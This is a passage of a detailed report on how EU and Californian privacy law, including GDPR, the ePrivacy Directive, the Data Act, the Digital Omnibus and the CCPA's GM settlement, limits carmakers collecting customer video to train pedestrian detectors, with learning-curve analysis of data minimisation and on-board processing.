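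A company needs no consent if the sole purpose of the access is to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested, such as navigation. Training fits neither exception. A driver who switches on navigation has asked for a route, and navigation works without sending clips to train a future detector.

Consent must be a free choice, so the carmaker cannot make it a condition of buying or leasing the car. According to the EDPB, someone who refuses must still be able to buy the car and drive it. An insurer that wants to track driving style must likewise offer a standard policy without tracking.

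Carmakers strongly object to this rule. In *For a strong data and industrial base* (2026), the German carmakers' association (VDA) argues that a consent-only rule disregards the GDPR's other legal grounds and in effect rules out later processing based on legitimate interest. The association was responding to a Commission proposal that would have moved the rule into the GDPR. It warned that the industry could in some cases lose up to 80% of the data relevant to developing new systems, but gave no calculation for this figure. Even if the figure is right, part of the loss would come from owners refusing consent, which the rule is meant to allow. A better argument for the industry is that owners who agree may drive in different places and at different times from those who refuse, which would skew the training set.

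Company fleets raise a further difficulty because the driver didn't order the connected services. The VDA points out that a "user" can be a company under the German law implementing the directive, so a fleet operator's request for a service can count as the user's request. That only resolves access to data in the car, and the carmaker still needs a GDPR ground for processing the driver's data. An employee's consent is seldom valid because it is hard to refuse an employer freely.

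The EDPB's guidelines on connected vehicles, adopted in 2021, also restrict how a carmaker may reuse data it collected for a service. Suppose a car sends fault codes and braking data so that a workshop can plan maintenance, and the carmaker later wants to train a model on them. Under the GDPR alone, it could argue that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The EDPB rejects this argument for data obtained from the car under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, because it would undermine the protection of the original consent. The carmaker must ask for consent again or point to a specific law. The guidelines aren't binding, and the directive regulates only storage and access. But the national authorities that impose the fines wrote the guidelines together, so a carmaker that relies on compatibility takes a considerable risk.

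### Which GDPR ground can cover training?

The GDPR lists six grounds, of which four could plausibly apply to the detector.

The carmaker can rely on the owner's consent to train on her data. It already has to ask her before it collects the clip, and the same request can cover training if it says so clearly. She can withdraw her consent at any time. Her consent does not cover data about other people who drive the car, such as her husband.

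The contract ground covers only processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. In its 2023 ruling against Meta, the CJEU required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. A car can brake for pedestrians without its owner's clips, so training on them fails this test. An insurer has a better case for calculating a customer's score if her policy is priced by driving style, but training the scoring model on her data mostly helps price other people's policies.

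Legal obligation is a weaker ground for training on footage of the public than it first appears. EU law requires new cars to have emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists, but it does not require manufacturers to film the public to build it. They can also use staged scenes, test cars and purchased datasets.

That leaves legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which does not depend on the person's agreement. Volkswagen relies on it in a privacy notice for video recordings made to research, develop and test vehicles. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 accepts that legitimate interest can cover training AI models and sets out a three-step test, of which the controller must pass every step.

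1. The controller must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, precisely described, and real rather than speculative. "Detecting pedestrians at dusk more reliably in our current models" qualifies. "Future AI products" is too vague.
2. The processing must be necessary, so it has to serve the interest and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Real street footage clearly helps a detector, because staged scenes miss much of what happens in traffic. The original faces are harder to defend, since Hukkelås and Lindseth found that replacing faces realistically costs a model very little performance. The carmaker also has to explain why it needs ten million clips a year.
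3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest. Here the EDPB considers the kind of data, the possible consequences, what people reasonably expect and any measures that reduce the impact. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway don't count as extra protection.

The third step is the least certain. Pedestrians expect drivers to see them, and perhaps dashcams to film them, but they probably don't expect a manufacturer to keep the footage for years and pay strangers to label it. Many of the people in the clips are children, whose interests the GDPR specifically protects. In the Meta case, the CJEU doubted that a social network's interest in improving its product could outweigh its users' rights.

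The detector has a stronger case than the social network, because it is meant to protect the people in the footage and the carmaker has no interest in who they are. It would probably pass if the carmaker replaced faces and number plates before anyone viewed the clips, discarded exact locations and kept footage only briefly, but would probably fail if the carmaker kept the original video indefinitely in case it became useful. These are predictions, because no court has ruled on such a case.

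### People outside the car

Companies that rely on legitimate interest don't need pedestrians' consent, but they must still inform them. The VDA argues that informing them is impossible with customers' cars, since Article 13 of the GDPR requires notice when the data is collected and the carmaker has no contact with the people its cars pass. The VDA wants an exception like the one for data obtained indirectly, which applies if informing people would take disproportionate effort.

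The CJEU made the industry's position harder in December 2025, in a case about ticket inspectors on Stockholm's public transport. It held that filming someone with a body camera is direct collection, so Article 13 applies and the exception for indirect collection doesn't. The main facts about the processing can go on a sign, with the rest somewhere easy to find. A test car can carry such a sign, and a German regulator fined Volkswagen in 2022 partly because its test car had none. Signs on 100,000 customers' cars are technically possible, but few owners would want one, and a pedestrian could hardly read it on a moving car.

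People can also object to processing based on legitimate interest. To do so, a pedestrian would first have to learn that a particular car filmed her. The carmaker would then have to find her among millions of clips, and searching by face would intrude on her privacy more than the original footage did. The GDPR does not require a company to identify people solely to comply with it. Because the right to object helps pedestrians so little, the carmaker's claim to legitimate interest depends even more on altering the images early.

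### Health, biometric and offence data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Legitimate interest alone is therefore not enough to train on such data.

A picture of a face becomes biometric data in this sense only when software processes it in a way that allows unique identification, which a pedestrian detector doesn't do. A system that recognises drivers by face does, and one that recognises them by pedal use may too, because the definition includes behaviour. For face or fingerprint unlocking, the EDPB wants the templates to stay encrypted in the car and the raw data never to be stored, which leaves the carmaker nothing to train on.

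Health data can enter the pipeline through labelling. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but Article 9 applies if a company processes the footage to deduce health information. An annotator who labels an identifiable person "wheelchair user" is arguably doing that. The carmaker has a good reason for the label, since a detector that misses wheelchair users is dangerous, but that doesn't by itself create an exception to Article 9. It is safer to make the person unrecognisable before adding the label.

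The same problem is more obvious in driver monitoring. The VDA wants to use gaze, reaction patterns and physiological signals to develop fatigue detection. The CJEU ruled in 2022 that Article 9 covers data that reveals a sensitive fact even indirectly. The VDA's paper and *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the European manufacturers' association ACEA, both ask lawmakers to limit the prohibition to data that reveals such a fact directly. For now, a company that trains on drivers' physiological signals should plan on explicit consent, which is easier to get from paid volunteers than from customers.

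Article 10 of the GDPR separately covers data about criminal offences, which private companies may process only if a law authorises them. The CJEU has applied it to penalty points for traffic offences. According to the EDPB's checklist, processing such data outside the vehicle, including speed combined with location, is generally forbidden. The carmaker should therefore remove speed readings and all but one rough position from its clips before uploading them. The clips may still show another driver running a red light, and the carmaker will find it harder to justify collecting such scenes deliberately than capturing them by chance.

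### What the EU Data Act adds

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A car's owner or long-term lessee can obtain readily available data and have the manufacturer pass it to a repairer, an insurer or another company. In *Automotive suppliers warn against weakening the EU Data Act* (2025), CLEPA welcomes this as a way for parts makers to get data that it says a few large companies now control. A recipient may use the data to train a model for a service the user has agreed to, but not to develop a competing car.

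The Data Act does not provide a legal ground under the GDPR for processing personal data, so if the owner asks for data that also concerns other drivers, the manufacturer needs a separate ground for sharing it. According to the VDA, manufacturers risk breaching the GDPR if they share such data and the Data Act if they refuse.

The Data Act also restricts the manufacturer's own training. A company that holds non-personal data from the product may use it only under a contract with the user. If a carmaker manages to anonymise its telemetry, the GDPR no longer applies to that data, but the carmaker still needs the user's agreement under the act. The VDA wants lawmakers to drop this restriction for anonymised data.

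### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to most of these European rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Inside Privacy, information would not be personal data for a holder that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary, balance their interests against those of the people affected, and give those people an unconditional right to object. They could also process sensitive data that remained in a training set if they took steps to avoid collecting it and removed what they found.

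The EDPB and the EDPS responded with a joint opinion. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they considered the new definition narrower than the case law requires and feared that companies would look for loopholes. They also raised concerns about the provision on AI training.

The Council, which represents the member states, took nearly a year to agree on its position. In its April 2026 draft, it still opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October it adopted a position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis, and keeps the current definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

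Cornelißen (2026) describes the proposal in *Daten-Omnibus*. Legitimate interest could be a legal basis for both developing and operating AI, but the balancing test would still apply. The exception for sensitive data would cover only data that is in a training set incidentally, so it would not help a carmaker that deliberately labels wheelchair users. Under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it, but processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. This would settle the labelling firm's position, which the CJEU left open in the SRB case.

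Supporters say the change would end a damaging uncertainty. The European AI Forum (2026), which speaks for start-ups, complains that AI training has no clear legal basis. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, counts the new article among the package's three genuine gains. The gain may be modest, however, because practitioners could already rely on legitimate interest with reasonable confidence, according to *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy profession's association, IAPP, which cites Opinion 28/2024.

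The privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards merely repeat duties already in the GDPR. The first claim seems too strong if the balancing test remains, though a company would certainly cite the new article in its favour. The second is more convincing, because the Council refers to the ordinary right to object in Article 21, under which a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional right. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed a special rule for AI because the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral, and that Spain wanted companies to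 keep having to justify their use of real data.

The Council's text would change little for the invented carmaker. It would strengthen the argument for training on footage of pedestrians, but Article 5(3) would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, so the carmaker would still need consent to get the clips out of the car. ACEA had asked for an exemption for purposes such as road safety. The exceptions Cornelißen lists include technical security and audience measurement, but not road safety or training.

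None of this is law yet. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint committee draft from June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards, but Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree. Ströbele Romero reports that the social democrat Marina Kaljurand refuses any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla calls for "a real deregulation agenda". The negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

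### California's notice and opt-out model

A carmaker in California does not have to choose a legal ground. It must tell people, at or before collection, what it collects, why, and whether it sells or shares the information. It may then collect and use the information unless a specific rule or a consumer's request prevents it. The owner in Los Angeles therefore has to find out about the upload and act to stop it, whereas the carmaker needs the Munich owner's agreement before the clip leaves her car.

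Her main right is to opt out of the sale or sharing of her information. A sale includes any disclosure to a third party for money or "other valuable consideration", and sharing means disclosure for advertising based on people's activity across different businesses. She can stop the carmaker from selling braking data to an insurer, and probably also from giving clips to a camera supplier in return for a discount, if the supplier uses them for its own products. For consumers under 16, the business needs consent before any sale. The opt-out doesn't cover the carmaker's own training of the detector, because training in-house is neither a sale nor sharing. It also doesn't cover sending clips to a labelling firm under a proper service-provider contract.

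A second right lets consumers limit the use of sensitive information, which includes health data, biometric data used for identification, and any location precise enough to place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). The clips' GPS positions are that precise. But the right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about the person. Training a pedestrian detector doesn't require such inferences, so the owner probably can't use this right to keep her locations out of the training set. The right could apply if the business trained a model to predict her habits from where she parks.

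Pedestrians who live in California are consumers under the CCPA even if they have never dealt with the carmaker. The carmaker can inform them more easily than in Europe, because a company that collects information about people who don't knowingly interact with it can generally post the notice on its website. However, an opt-out is of little use to pedestrians who don't know which company filmed them.

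California does require consent before a business uses personal information for a purpose that the consumer would not reasonably expect and that is incompatible with the purpose it disclosed (section 7002 of the CCPA regulations). A carmaker that collected location data for roadside assistance therefore can't assume that a general privacy notice lets it train any model it chooses on that data. California has enforced the act's purpose limits against General Motors.

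## How much data may be collected and kept for training?

The GDPR and the CCPA both limit how much data a company may collect, and how long it may keep it, based on the purpose. The invented carmaker therefore can't collect as many custom

clips as it likes, even if a legal ground under the GDPR or a proper notice under the CCPA allows it to train its detector on them.

### The legal tests

| | GDPR | CCPA |
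|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Article 5(1)(c): adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose makes necessary | Section 1798.100(c): reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose |
| Storage time | Article 5(1)(e): in identifiable form for no longer than the purpose requires | The same test covers retention, and the company must disclose its retention periods or how it sets them |
| Design of systems | Article 25: minimisation built in, and applied by default | No general rule, but section 7002 of the regulations gives weight to safeguards |
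| Effect of consent | The limits still apply | The limits still apply |

Under the minimisation principle, as explained in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, data is necessary if the company cannot reasonably achieve its purpose without it. Training a detector may require pictures of pedestrians at dusk, but not the VIN of the car that filmed them.

Proportionality also requires the benefit to be worth the intrusion. Suppose recording every journey in full would slightly improve a carmaker's detector, and nothing less would. The recordings would be necessary for that improvement but out of proportion to it. The GDPR's minimisation clause mentions necessity but not proportionality. However, the CJEU treats minimisation as an expression of proportionality, so the GDPR and CCPA are closer than their wording suggests.

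The version of Section 7002 published by CalPrivacy (2026) requires a company to weigh the minimum information needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm, such as encryption or automatic deletion. As an example of harm, it gives precise location data revealing visits to a doctor.

Article 25 of the GDPR applies from the moment a controller decides how it will process data, so it covers choices that engineers make years before the first upload, such as which fields the car's software can send. The controller's data protection measures must suit the risk, allowing for cost and the state of the art. By default, a company may process only the data needed for each specific purpose, and the same limit applies to how long it keeps the data and how many people can access it. A supplier that merely builds the camera is not a controller, so Article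 25 does not bind it, and the carmaker has to put these requirements in its purchase contract.

European authorities have applied the limits to data that companies had obtained lawfully. In 2022, the CJEU ruled on a test database that the Hungarian internet provider Digi had created by copying customer records to fix a technical fault. Digi left the copy in place until an ethical hacker found it. The CJEU accepted that testing could be compatible with the original purpose, but held that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs required. Machine-learning teams routinely make similar copies. In a 2024 case against Meta, the CJEU held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data.

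The French authority, CNIL, applied the same principles to cars in 2022, when it fined the car-sharing company Ubeeqo €175,000. Ubeeqo's rental cars sent their position every 500 metres while moving. The company said it tracked them to deal with theft, manage the fleet and help after accidents, but CNIL found that none of these purposes required near-constant tracking. A company can, for example, start locating a stolen car once somebody reports the theft.

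All of these tests depend on how the company defines its purpose, and "improving our models" is a weak definition. More data nearly always improves a model a little, so the company would never have enough. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, warned in 2013 that purposes such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. A better purpose would be to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians in a defined test. A company could still pick an ambitious number to justify collecting whatever it wanted, so it should be able to explain how it chose the number.

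A carmaker might also call its work scientific research, for which Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would support this argument by defining research to include technological development with a commercial aim. The carmaker would still have to limit the amount of data, because the GDPR's research rules require minimisation.

### The General Motors case

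The first lawsuit to enforce the CCPA's minimisation rule was against the carmaker General Motors (GM). GM offers OnStar, a connected-car service that gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), GM began collecting subscribers' names and contact details in 2016, together with data on speed, hard braking, rapid acceleration and location. The driving data came through Smart Driver, an app feature that gave people feedback on their driving.

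From 2020 to 2024, GM sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians to the data brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, which wanted to develop driver ratings for insurers. GM earned about $20 million from these sales nationwide. Some insurers in other states raised customers' premiums. The California Attorney General's statement *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) reported no such effect on Californians, probably because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates.

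The Attorney General brought a single claim under the CCPA, which covered missing notices and opt-outs as well as purpose limitation and minimisation. Further claims concerned false advertising and unfair competition. The minimisation part of the CCPA claim had three grounds:

- GM kept driving and location data long after OnStar and Smart Driver needed it, and appears to have kept all its driving data since 2016.
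- GM gave LexisNexis precise positions, including the places where people parked, although LexisNexis did not use them for its ratings.
- GM sold Californians' driving data for a purpose that insurers could not lawfully use it for in California.

The ground about location is the most instructive for anyone designing a pipeline, because the state could compare two buyers of the data. Verisk wanted to build the same kind of product as the other buyer, but its contract barred GM from sending precise positions, which was good evidence that a driver rating didn't need them. When the investigators asked GM why it had treated the two buyers differently, it answered only that the contracts required it. A carmaker would face a similar problem if one of its labelling firms worked well without GPS positions and it still sent them to the others.

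GM had a written policy from 2019 that required data minimisation and risk assessments, but it could not produce an assessment of its original decision to sell the data.

GM settled without admitting liability. A judge approved the settlement in the Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), signed on 12 May 2026, four days after the state filed its complaint. No court has examined the evidence or ruled on what minimisation requires. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties. That is less than it earned from the sales nationwide, though the law firm Finnegan puts it at nearly five times the previous CCPA record, a $2.75 million settlement with Disney.

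For five years, GM may not sell or disclose driving data to consumer reporting agencies, including data brokers like these two, without the customer's consent. It also had 180 days to delete the driving data it had kept, so the deadline was no earlier than 8 November 2026. According to White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*, many of the duties resemble those in GM's earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

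For machine learning, the exceptions to deletion matter more than the deadline. GM may keep data that it needs to improve or develop products and technology, as long as that work excludes marketing and GM gives outside companies only deidentified data. The judgment's consent requirement has the same exception. GM can therefore continue to train models in-house on braking and location records linked to named customers. Section 7002 still limits GM to keeping what this work reasonably needs, but the judgment doesn't specify how much that is.

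Lawyers disagree about how much the case changes. In *GM Privacy Penalty Signals A Change In Calif. Enforcement*, Arndt-Johnson (2026) sees a structural shift in privacy law from requiring companies to disclose how they use data to constraining how they use it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales*, the Attorney General argued that developing driver ratings would probably have been incompatible with OnStar's purpose even if GM had told customers about it. This supports Arndt-Johnson's view, because if courts accept the argument, disclosure alone will not permit an unrelated use.

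The law firm DLA Piper is more cautious. GM's privacy policy denied sales that GM was making, so the state had a strong case without relying on data minimisation, and one settlement doesn't establish a pattern. DLA Piper advised companies to watch whether minimisation became a leading claim in the next two or three Californian cases.

So far, the later cases favour the cautious view. In August, CalPrivacy (2026) relied on minimisation against the data broker LocateSmarter, but only because it required people to provide the last four digits of their Social Security number to opt out. LocateSmarter had to pay $116,490, partly for registering late. The California Attorney General's October settlement with Lyft and the Hertz fine in November were both about opt-outs. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* describes a similar case. None of these cases helps a carmaker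 work out how many clips it may keep for development.

### How much does another million clips help?

Engineers can measure part of the answer with a learning curve, which shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. They train the same model on random samples of, say, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million clips, test each version on the same held-out clips, and fit a curve to the results. Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) did this for tasks including translation, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Error generally followed a power law:

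error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The floor *a* is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the engineers add, for example because some labels are wrong. The constant *b* sets the scale, and *c* determines how quickly the error falls as *n* grows. Hestness and colleagues found values of *c* between roughly 0.07 and 0.35.

Suppose the invented detector follows error(n) = 0.05 + 2·n^(−0.3), where the error is the share of pedestrians it misses in a test.

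| Training clips | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 8.2% |
| 2 million | 7.6% |
| 4 million | 7.1% |
| 10 million | 6.6% |

The second million clips reduce the error by 0.6 percentage points, so the detector finds about six more pedestrians in every thousand. But the ten-millionth clip helps only about a twentieth as much as the millionth, and halving the error above the floor takes ten times as many clips.

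The second million clips would help the detector find six more pedestrians in every thousand. That matters much more than a slightly better film recommendation, even though a car usually gets several chances to detect the same person. The carmaker has to weigh this gain against collecting another 2,800 hours of street footage, about five weeks of uploads. It also has to show that it can't get the same gain with less data. If correcting bad labels lowered the floor on the miss rate from 5% to 4.4%, the detector would reach a 7.6% miss rate with the first million clips alone.

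The carmaker could also look at which pedestrians the detector misses. If most of them appear at dusk, and dusk scenes make up 2% of uploads, a second million clips chosen at random would contain only about 20,000 useful ones. The carmaker could request just those 20,000 and get most of the benefit. On these assumptions, the second million isn't necessary. The carmaker would have a much better case for collecting it if it had tried both remedies and the error had stayed at 8.2%.

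A developer can also use a learning curve to convert a performance target into a limit on the number of clips. On the invented curve, a 7% target requires about 4.6 million clips and a 6% target about 47 million, or four and a half years of uploads. A 5% target is unreachable with any number of clips. These estimates are sensitive to the curve's floor. If the true floor is 5.5%, the 7% target requires 12 million clips.

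Rafid Mahmood and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on a range of computer-vision tasks in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* They found that a curve can fit existing results well but still poorly estimate how much data is needed to reach a target. Collecting data in several rounds, with a new estimate after each, worked considerably better. This also suits data minimisation, because the carmaker can stop after any round.

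### Experiments on minimisation

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Asia Biega and colleagues (2020) tested minimisation on recommender systems using two public datasets, one with 20 million film ratings. They gave the system only some of each user's ratings, chosen at random or by a rule such as "most recent", and measured how much worse its recommendations became. The average decline could be small, but some users' recommendations worsened much more than others'. A carmaker that checks only average error could therefore decide it has enough data while its detector still misses too many wheelchair users. It needs to plot error against the amount of data separately for each such group.

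*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Divya Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses the learning curve to decide when to stop collecting data. Its method, FIDO, re-estimates the curve as data arrives and stops when the expected improvement from more data falls below a threshold. It fits separate power laws to different phases of the curve because the early phase is often a bad guide to the later one. Many other types of curve systematically overestimated the benefit of more data, so a company that used one of them would collect too much in good faith. People still have to choose the threshold, and proportionality applies to that choice.

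*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as one of optimisation. Imagine the dataset as a table, with one row per person and one column per kind of information. The aim is to keep as few cells as possible, subject to

L(model trained on the reduced table) − L(model trained on the full table) ≤ α,

where *L* is the model's loss and *α* is the loss of quality that the company will accept. The algorithm can delete different cells for different people. Ganesh and colleagues then attacked the reduced datasets and found that privacy often improved less than the number of deleted cells suggested. One reason is that an attacker can infer a missing value from related ones. A carmaker that deletes home addresses gains little if it keeps the place where each car starts in the morning. It should therefore test separately how much data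 it has removed and how easily someone could still identify people.

These experiments used much smaller models than those that drive cars. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo used 500,000 hours of driving data to train models that predict how road users will move and plan the car's path. Performance improved as a power law of computing power, and the best use of extra computing power was to enlarge both the model and the dataset. This is good evidence for the industry's claim that very large collections remain useful. At its current rate, the invented carmaker would need about 17 years to upload that many hours. But Waymo runs its own fleet, so the result is weak evidence about whether a company needs to collect that much from customers' private cars.

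### What to cut

Besides reducing the number of clips, a carmaker can remove fields, make values less precise, shorten recordings and delete them sooner.

| | First design | Reduced design |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Video, VIN, time, position, speed | Video, random code, time, type of place |
| Precision | Exact second and GPS position | Hour of the day; "town street" or "motorway" |
| Duration | 300 frames per clip | 20 frames per clip |
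| Retention | Indefinite | 90 days if unlabelled; yearly review if labelled |

Engineers can check each reduction in the data by training the detector with and without it. *From Principle to Practice* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to decide how precise the data must be. The method replaces exact values with ranges or broader categories and looks for the coarsest version that still supports good predictions. The company can then collect only the coarse values, so it never holds the exact ones.

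Keeping less of each video has the largest effect in this example. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that examines one image at a time learns little from the thirtieth frame in a second that it didn't learn from the first. Keeping two frames a second reduces the carmaker's weekly intake from 60 million images to 4 million. A model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk needs continuous motion, so its developers would have to shorten the clips instead.

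Retention is harder to reduce because engineers reuse old data. They may need a clip to retrain the model, or to find out why it failed. CNIL's guidance on developing AI accepts storage for maintenance or improvement after developers no longer need daily access, if the company keeps the data separately and restricts who can open it. That is a reasonable compromise for labelled clips that the carmaker has actually used. It's a poor excuse for keeping clips that nobody has opened in three months. With a 90-day limit, the carmaker would hold at most about 2.6 million unlabelled clips, instead of adding more than ten million a year. (Deleting clips doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and safety rules may require some recordings regardless.)

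### Rare events

Developers of driving systems object that nobody can choose the most important data in advance. A detector that reliably detects ordinary pedestrians may still miss a man carrying a mattress or a child lying in the road. If the carmaker collects only the data it knows it needs, it may never record the situations that lead to fatal crashes. A clip that looks useless when it is recorded may also be the only example of a problem that engineers discover later.

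This is a serious objection, but random bulk collection is a poor remedy. If a scene occurs once in a million clips, the carmaker's yearly upload contains about ten examples. The car's selection software can search a far larger stream for such scenes. In *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Yupeng Zheng and colleagues trained driving models on about 4 million recorded examples from 23 types of scenario and found that adding a small amount of data from rare scenarios considerably improved performance in those scenarios. Ben Sorscher and colleagues reached a related result for image recognition in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). When data is plentiful, a model can learn more efficiently from hard examples than from a random sample, although hard examples are a bad choice when data is scarce.

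Targeted collection, however, finds only scenes that somebody has described or that make the detector uncertain. If the detector confidently mistakes a crouching child for a bin, nothing triggers an upload. The best justification for collecting clips without a specific reason is that a small random sample can reveal such errors. If the carmaker kept 1% of its present uploads at random, it would have 104,000 clips after a year, with about ten examples of anything that occurs once in 10,000 clips. That is enough for engineers to notice a problem and request more footage of it. For a scene that occurs once in a million clips, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, so the carmaker would still have to rely on staged scenes, simulation and near-miss reports.

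## What can be processed in the vehicle instead of the cloud?

A carmaker can also expose less data by processing more of it in the car. The pedestrian detector already runs there, because a car can't wait for a server before it brakes. Development work, especially training, is harder to move into the car.

### What the EDPB asks for

The European authorities set out their preference for local processing in the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). Companies should process data in the car, or on a phone connected to it, whenever possible. The EDPB summary of June 2026 gives two reasons: local processing reduces security risks and gives users more control. It applies the idea to four kinds of data:

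- Driving style: an insurer should receive only an aggregated score. The raw braking and acceleration data should stay in the car or, failing that, with an independent telematics provider.
- Location: a company should not collect it continuously by default. Users must be able to switch tracking off, and an icon should show when it is on.
- Biometric templates and traffic offences: both stay in the car, and drivers must have a non-biometric alternative such as a key or PIN.

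The phrase "whenever possible" is open to interpretation. A car can easily calculate an insurance score, so an insurer would struggle to justify collecting the raw data. Drivers would find it hard to dispute a score without the underlying readings, so the car should keep those long enough to allow a challenge. The case for training models in the car is weaker, mainly because somebody has to label the images.

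### What cars and their apps send out today

*Automatic Transmission* (2026), a study by Northeastern University with the US organisation Consumer Reports, recorded the traffic of 21 vehicles and 30 companion apps. Walford (2026) describes the method in *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars Shows OEM Apps Sharing*. The researchers put one car at a time in a tent that blocks radio signals and connected it to a Wi-Fi access point that logged its outgoing traffic. They tested cars parked, at moderate speeds, and during hard braking and swerving. They also accepted every request for consent, as a driver who wanted all the functions would.

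Nineteen of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party (James, 2026, *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*). Most of the traffic was encrypted (Laskov, 2026, *A car hacker’s gold mine for connected cars*), so the study is better evidence of where data goes than of what it contains. It also can't show what carmakers do with data on their own servers, including whether they train models on it.

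The Cadillac Lyriq and Tesla's Model 3 were among the cars that contacted the most advertising and analytics companies. The Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista produced no advertising or tracking traffic, so a connected car evidently doesn't need such traffic.

The apps were worse than the cars, with 28 of the 30 sharing data with an advertising or analytics firm and seven sending out identifying details such as names, email addresses or precise locations, according to *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026). Apps from General Motors, Honda, Nissan and Lincoln sent VINs together with an email address or location. One of them was myBuick, although the Buick in the tent had sent nothing to advertisers. Careful engineering in the car does little to protect privacy if the owner's phone shares the same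 kind of data.

Carmakers replied that customers opt in to the sharing. Many said they bar some recipients from using or selling the data independently. Consumer Reports objected that drivers often don't know what they are accepting, and that some carmakers warn drivers the vehicle may not work if they opt out. That warning would be hard to defend in the EU, where the EDPB expects customers to be able to drive the car even if they refuse. Smalley adds that Honda told a vendor to delete its location data.

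### Uploading only on a trigger

With triggered upload, the car records video into a short buffer, and software checks each frame against conditions set by the carmaker. When a frame meets a condition, the software saves the seconds around it, removes unneeded fields, encrypts the clip and queues it for upload. The car constantly overwrites the rest of the video.

This protects people in the discarded video but not those in the uploaded clip. The trigger can also reveal information about the driver, as when a clip is marked "hard braking".

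Triggers that save clips by mistake expose the people filmed for no benefit. A car that drives an hour a day films about 756,000 frames a week. If the software wrongly reacts to one frame in 100,000, it produces seven or eight false alarms a week, more than enough to fill the hypothetical carmaker's quota of two clips. A larger model could recheck the saved clips while the car is parked and delete the false alarms.

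Triggers also let a carmaker search footage from customers' cameras. An engineer who can request footage of children at dusk could use similar software to look for one number plate, and a government might demand that the carmaker do so. The carmaker should therefore limit who can issue triggers, and its cars should reject any trigger that a second person hasn't approved.

### Removing and coarsening fields on board

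Pape and colleagues designed a "privacy manager", a program that sits between the car's sensors and its apps. Each app comes with a manifest that lists the data it needs and how precise that data must be. The privacy manager can then give the app the raw data, mask or coarsen it first, or do the calculation itself and release only the result.

Processing data in the car can greatly reduce how much is sent to the cloud. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) reports that one carmaker collected speed about 25 times a second, or 90,000 readings an hour. If an insurer wants to know how often someone brakes hard, the car can count the hard stops and send one number per trip.

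Pape and colleagues also propose encrypting data according to its purpose. With attribute-based encryption, the car encrypts each item so that only a key with the right attributes, such as "maintenance", can decrypt it. This keeps the marketing department from reading maintenance data, but it can't stop the maintenance department from misusing data it has decrypted.

Coarsened data still contains whatever detail the carmaker chooses to keep. Video is the hardest data to anonymize, even after the car has blurred faces and plates. The connection can also identify the car, because the server has to check that an upload comes from a genuine vehicle. An intermediary that doesn't collude with the carmaker can check the car's identity and pass on only the data. Giving each clip a new random code would prevent the carmaker from linking a car's clips by code, but would also make them harder to find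 when the owner asks to have them deleted.

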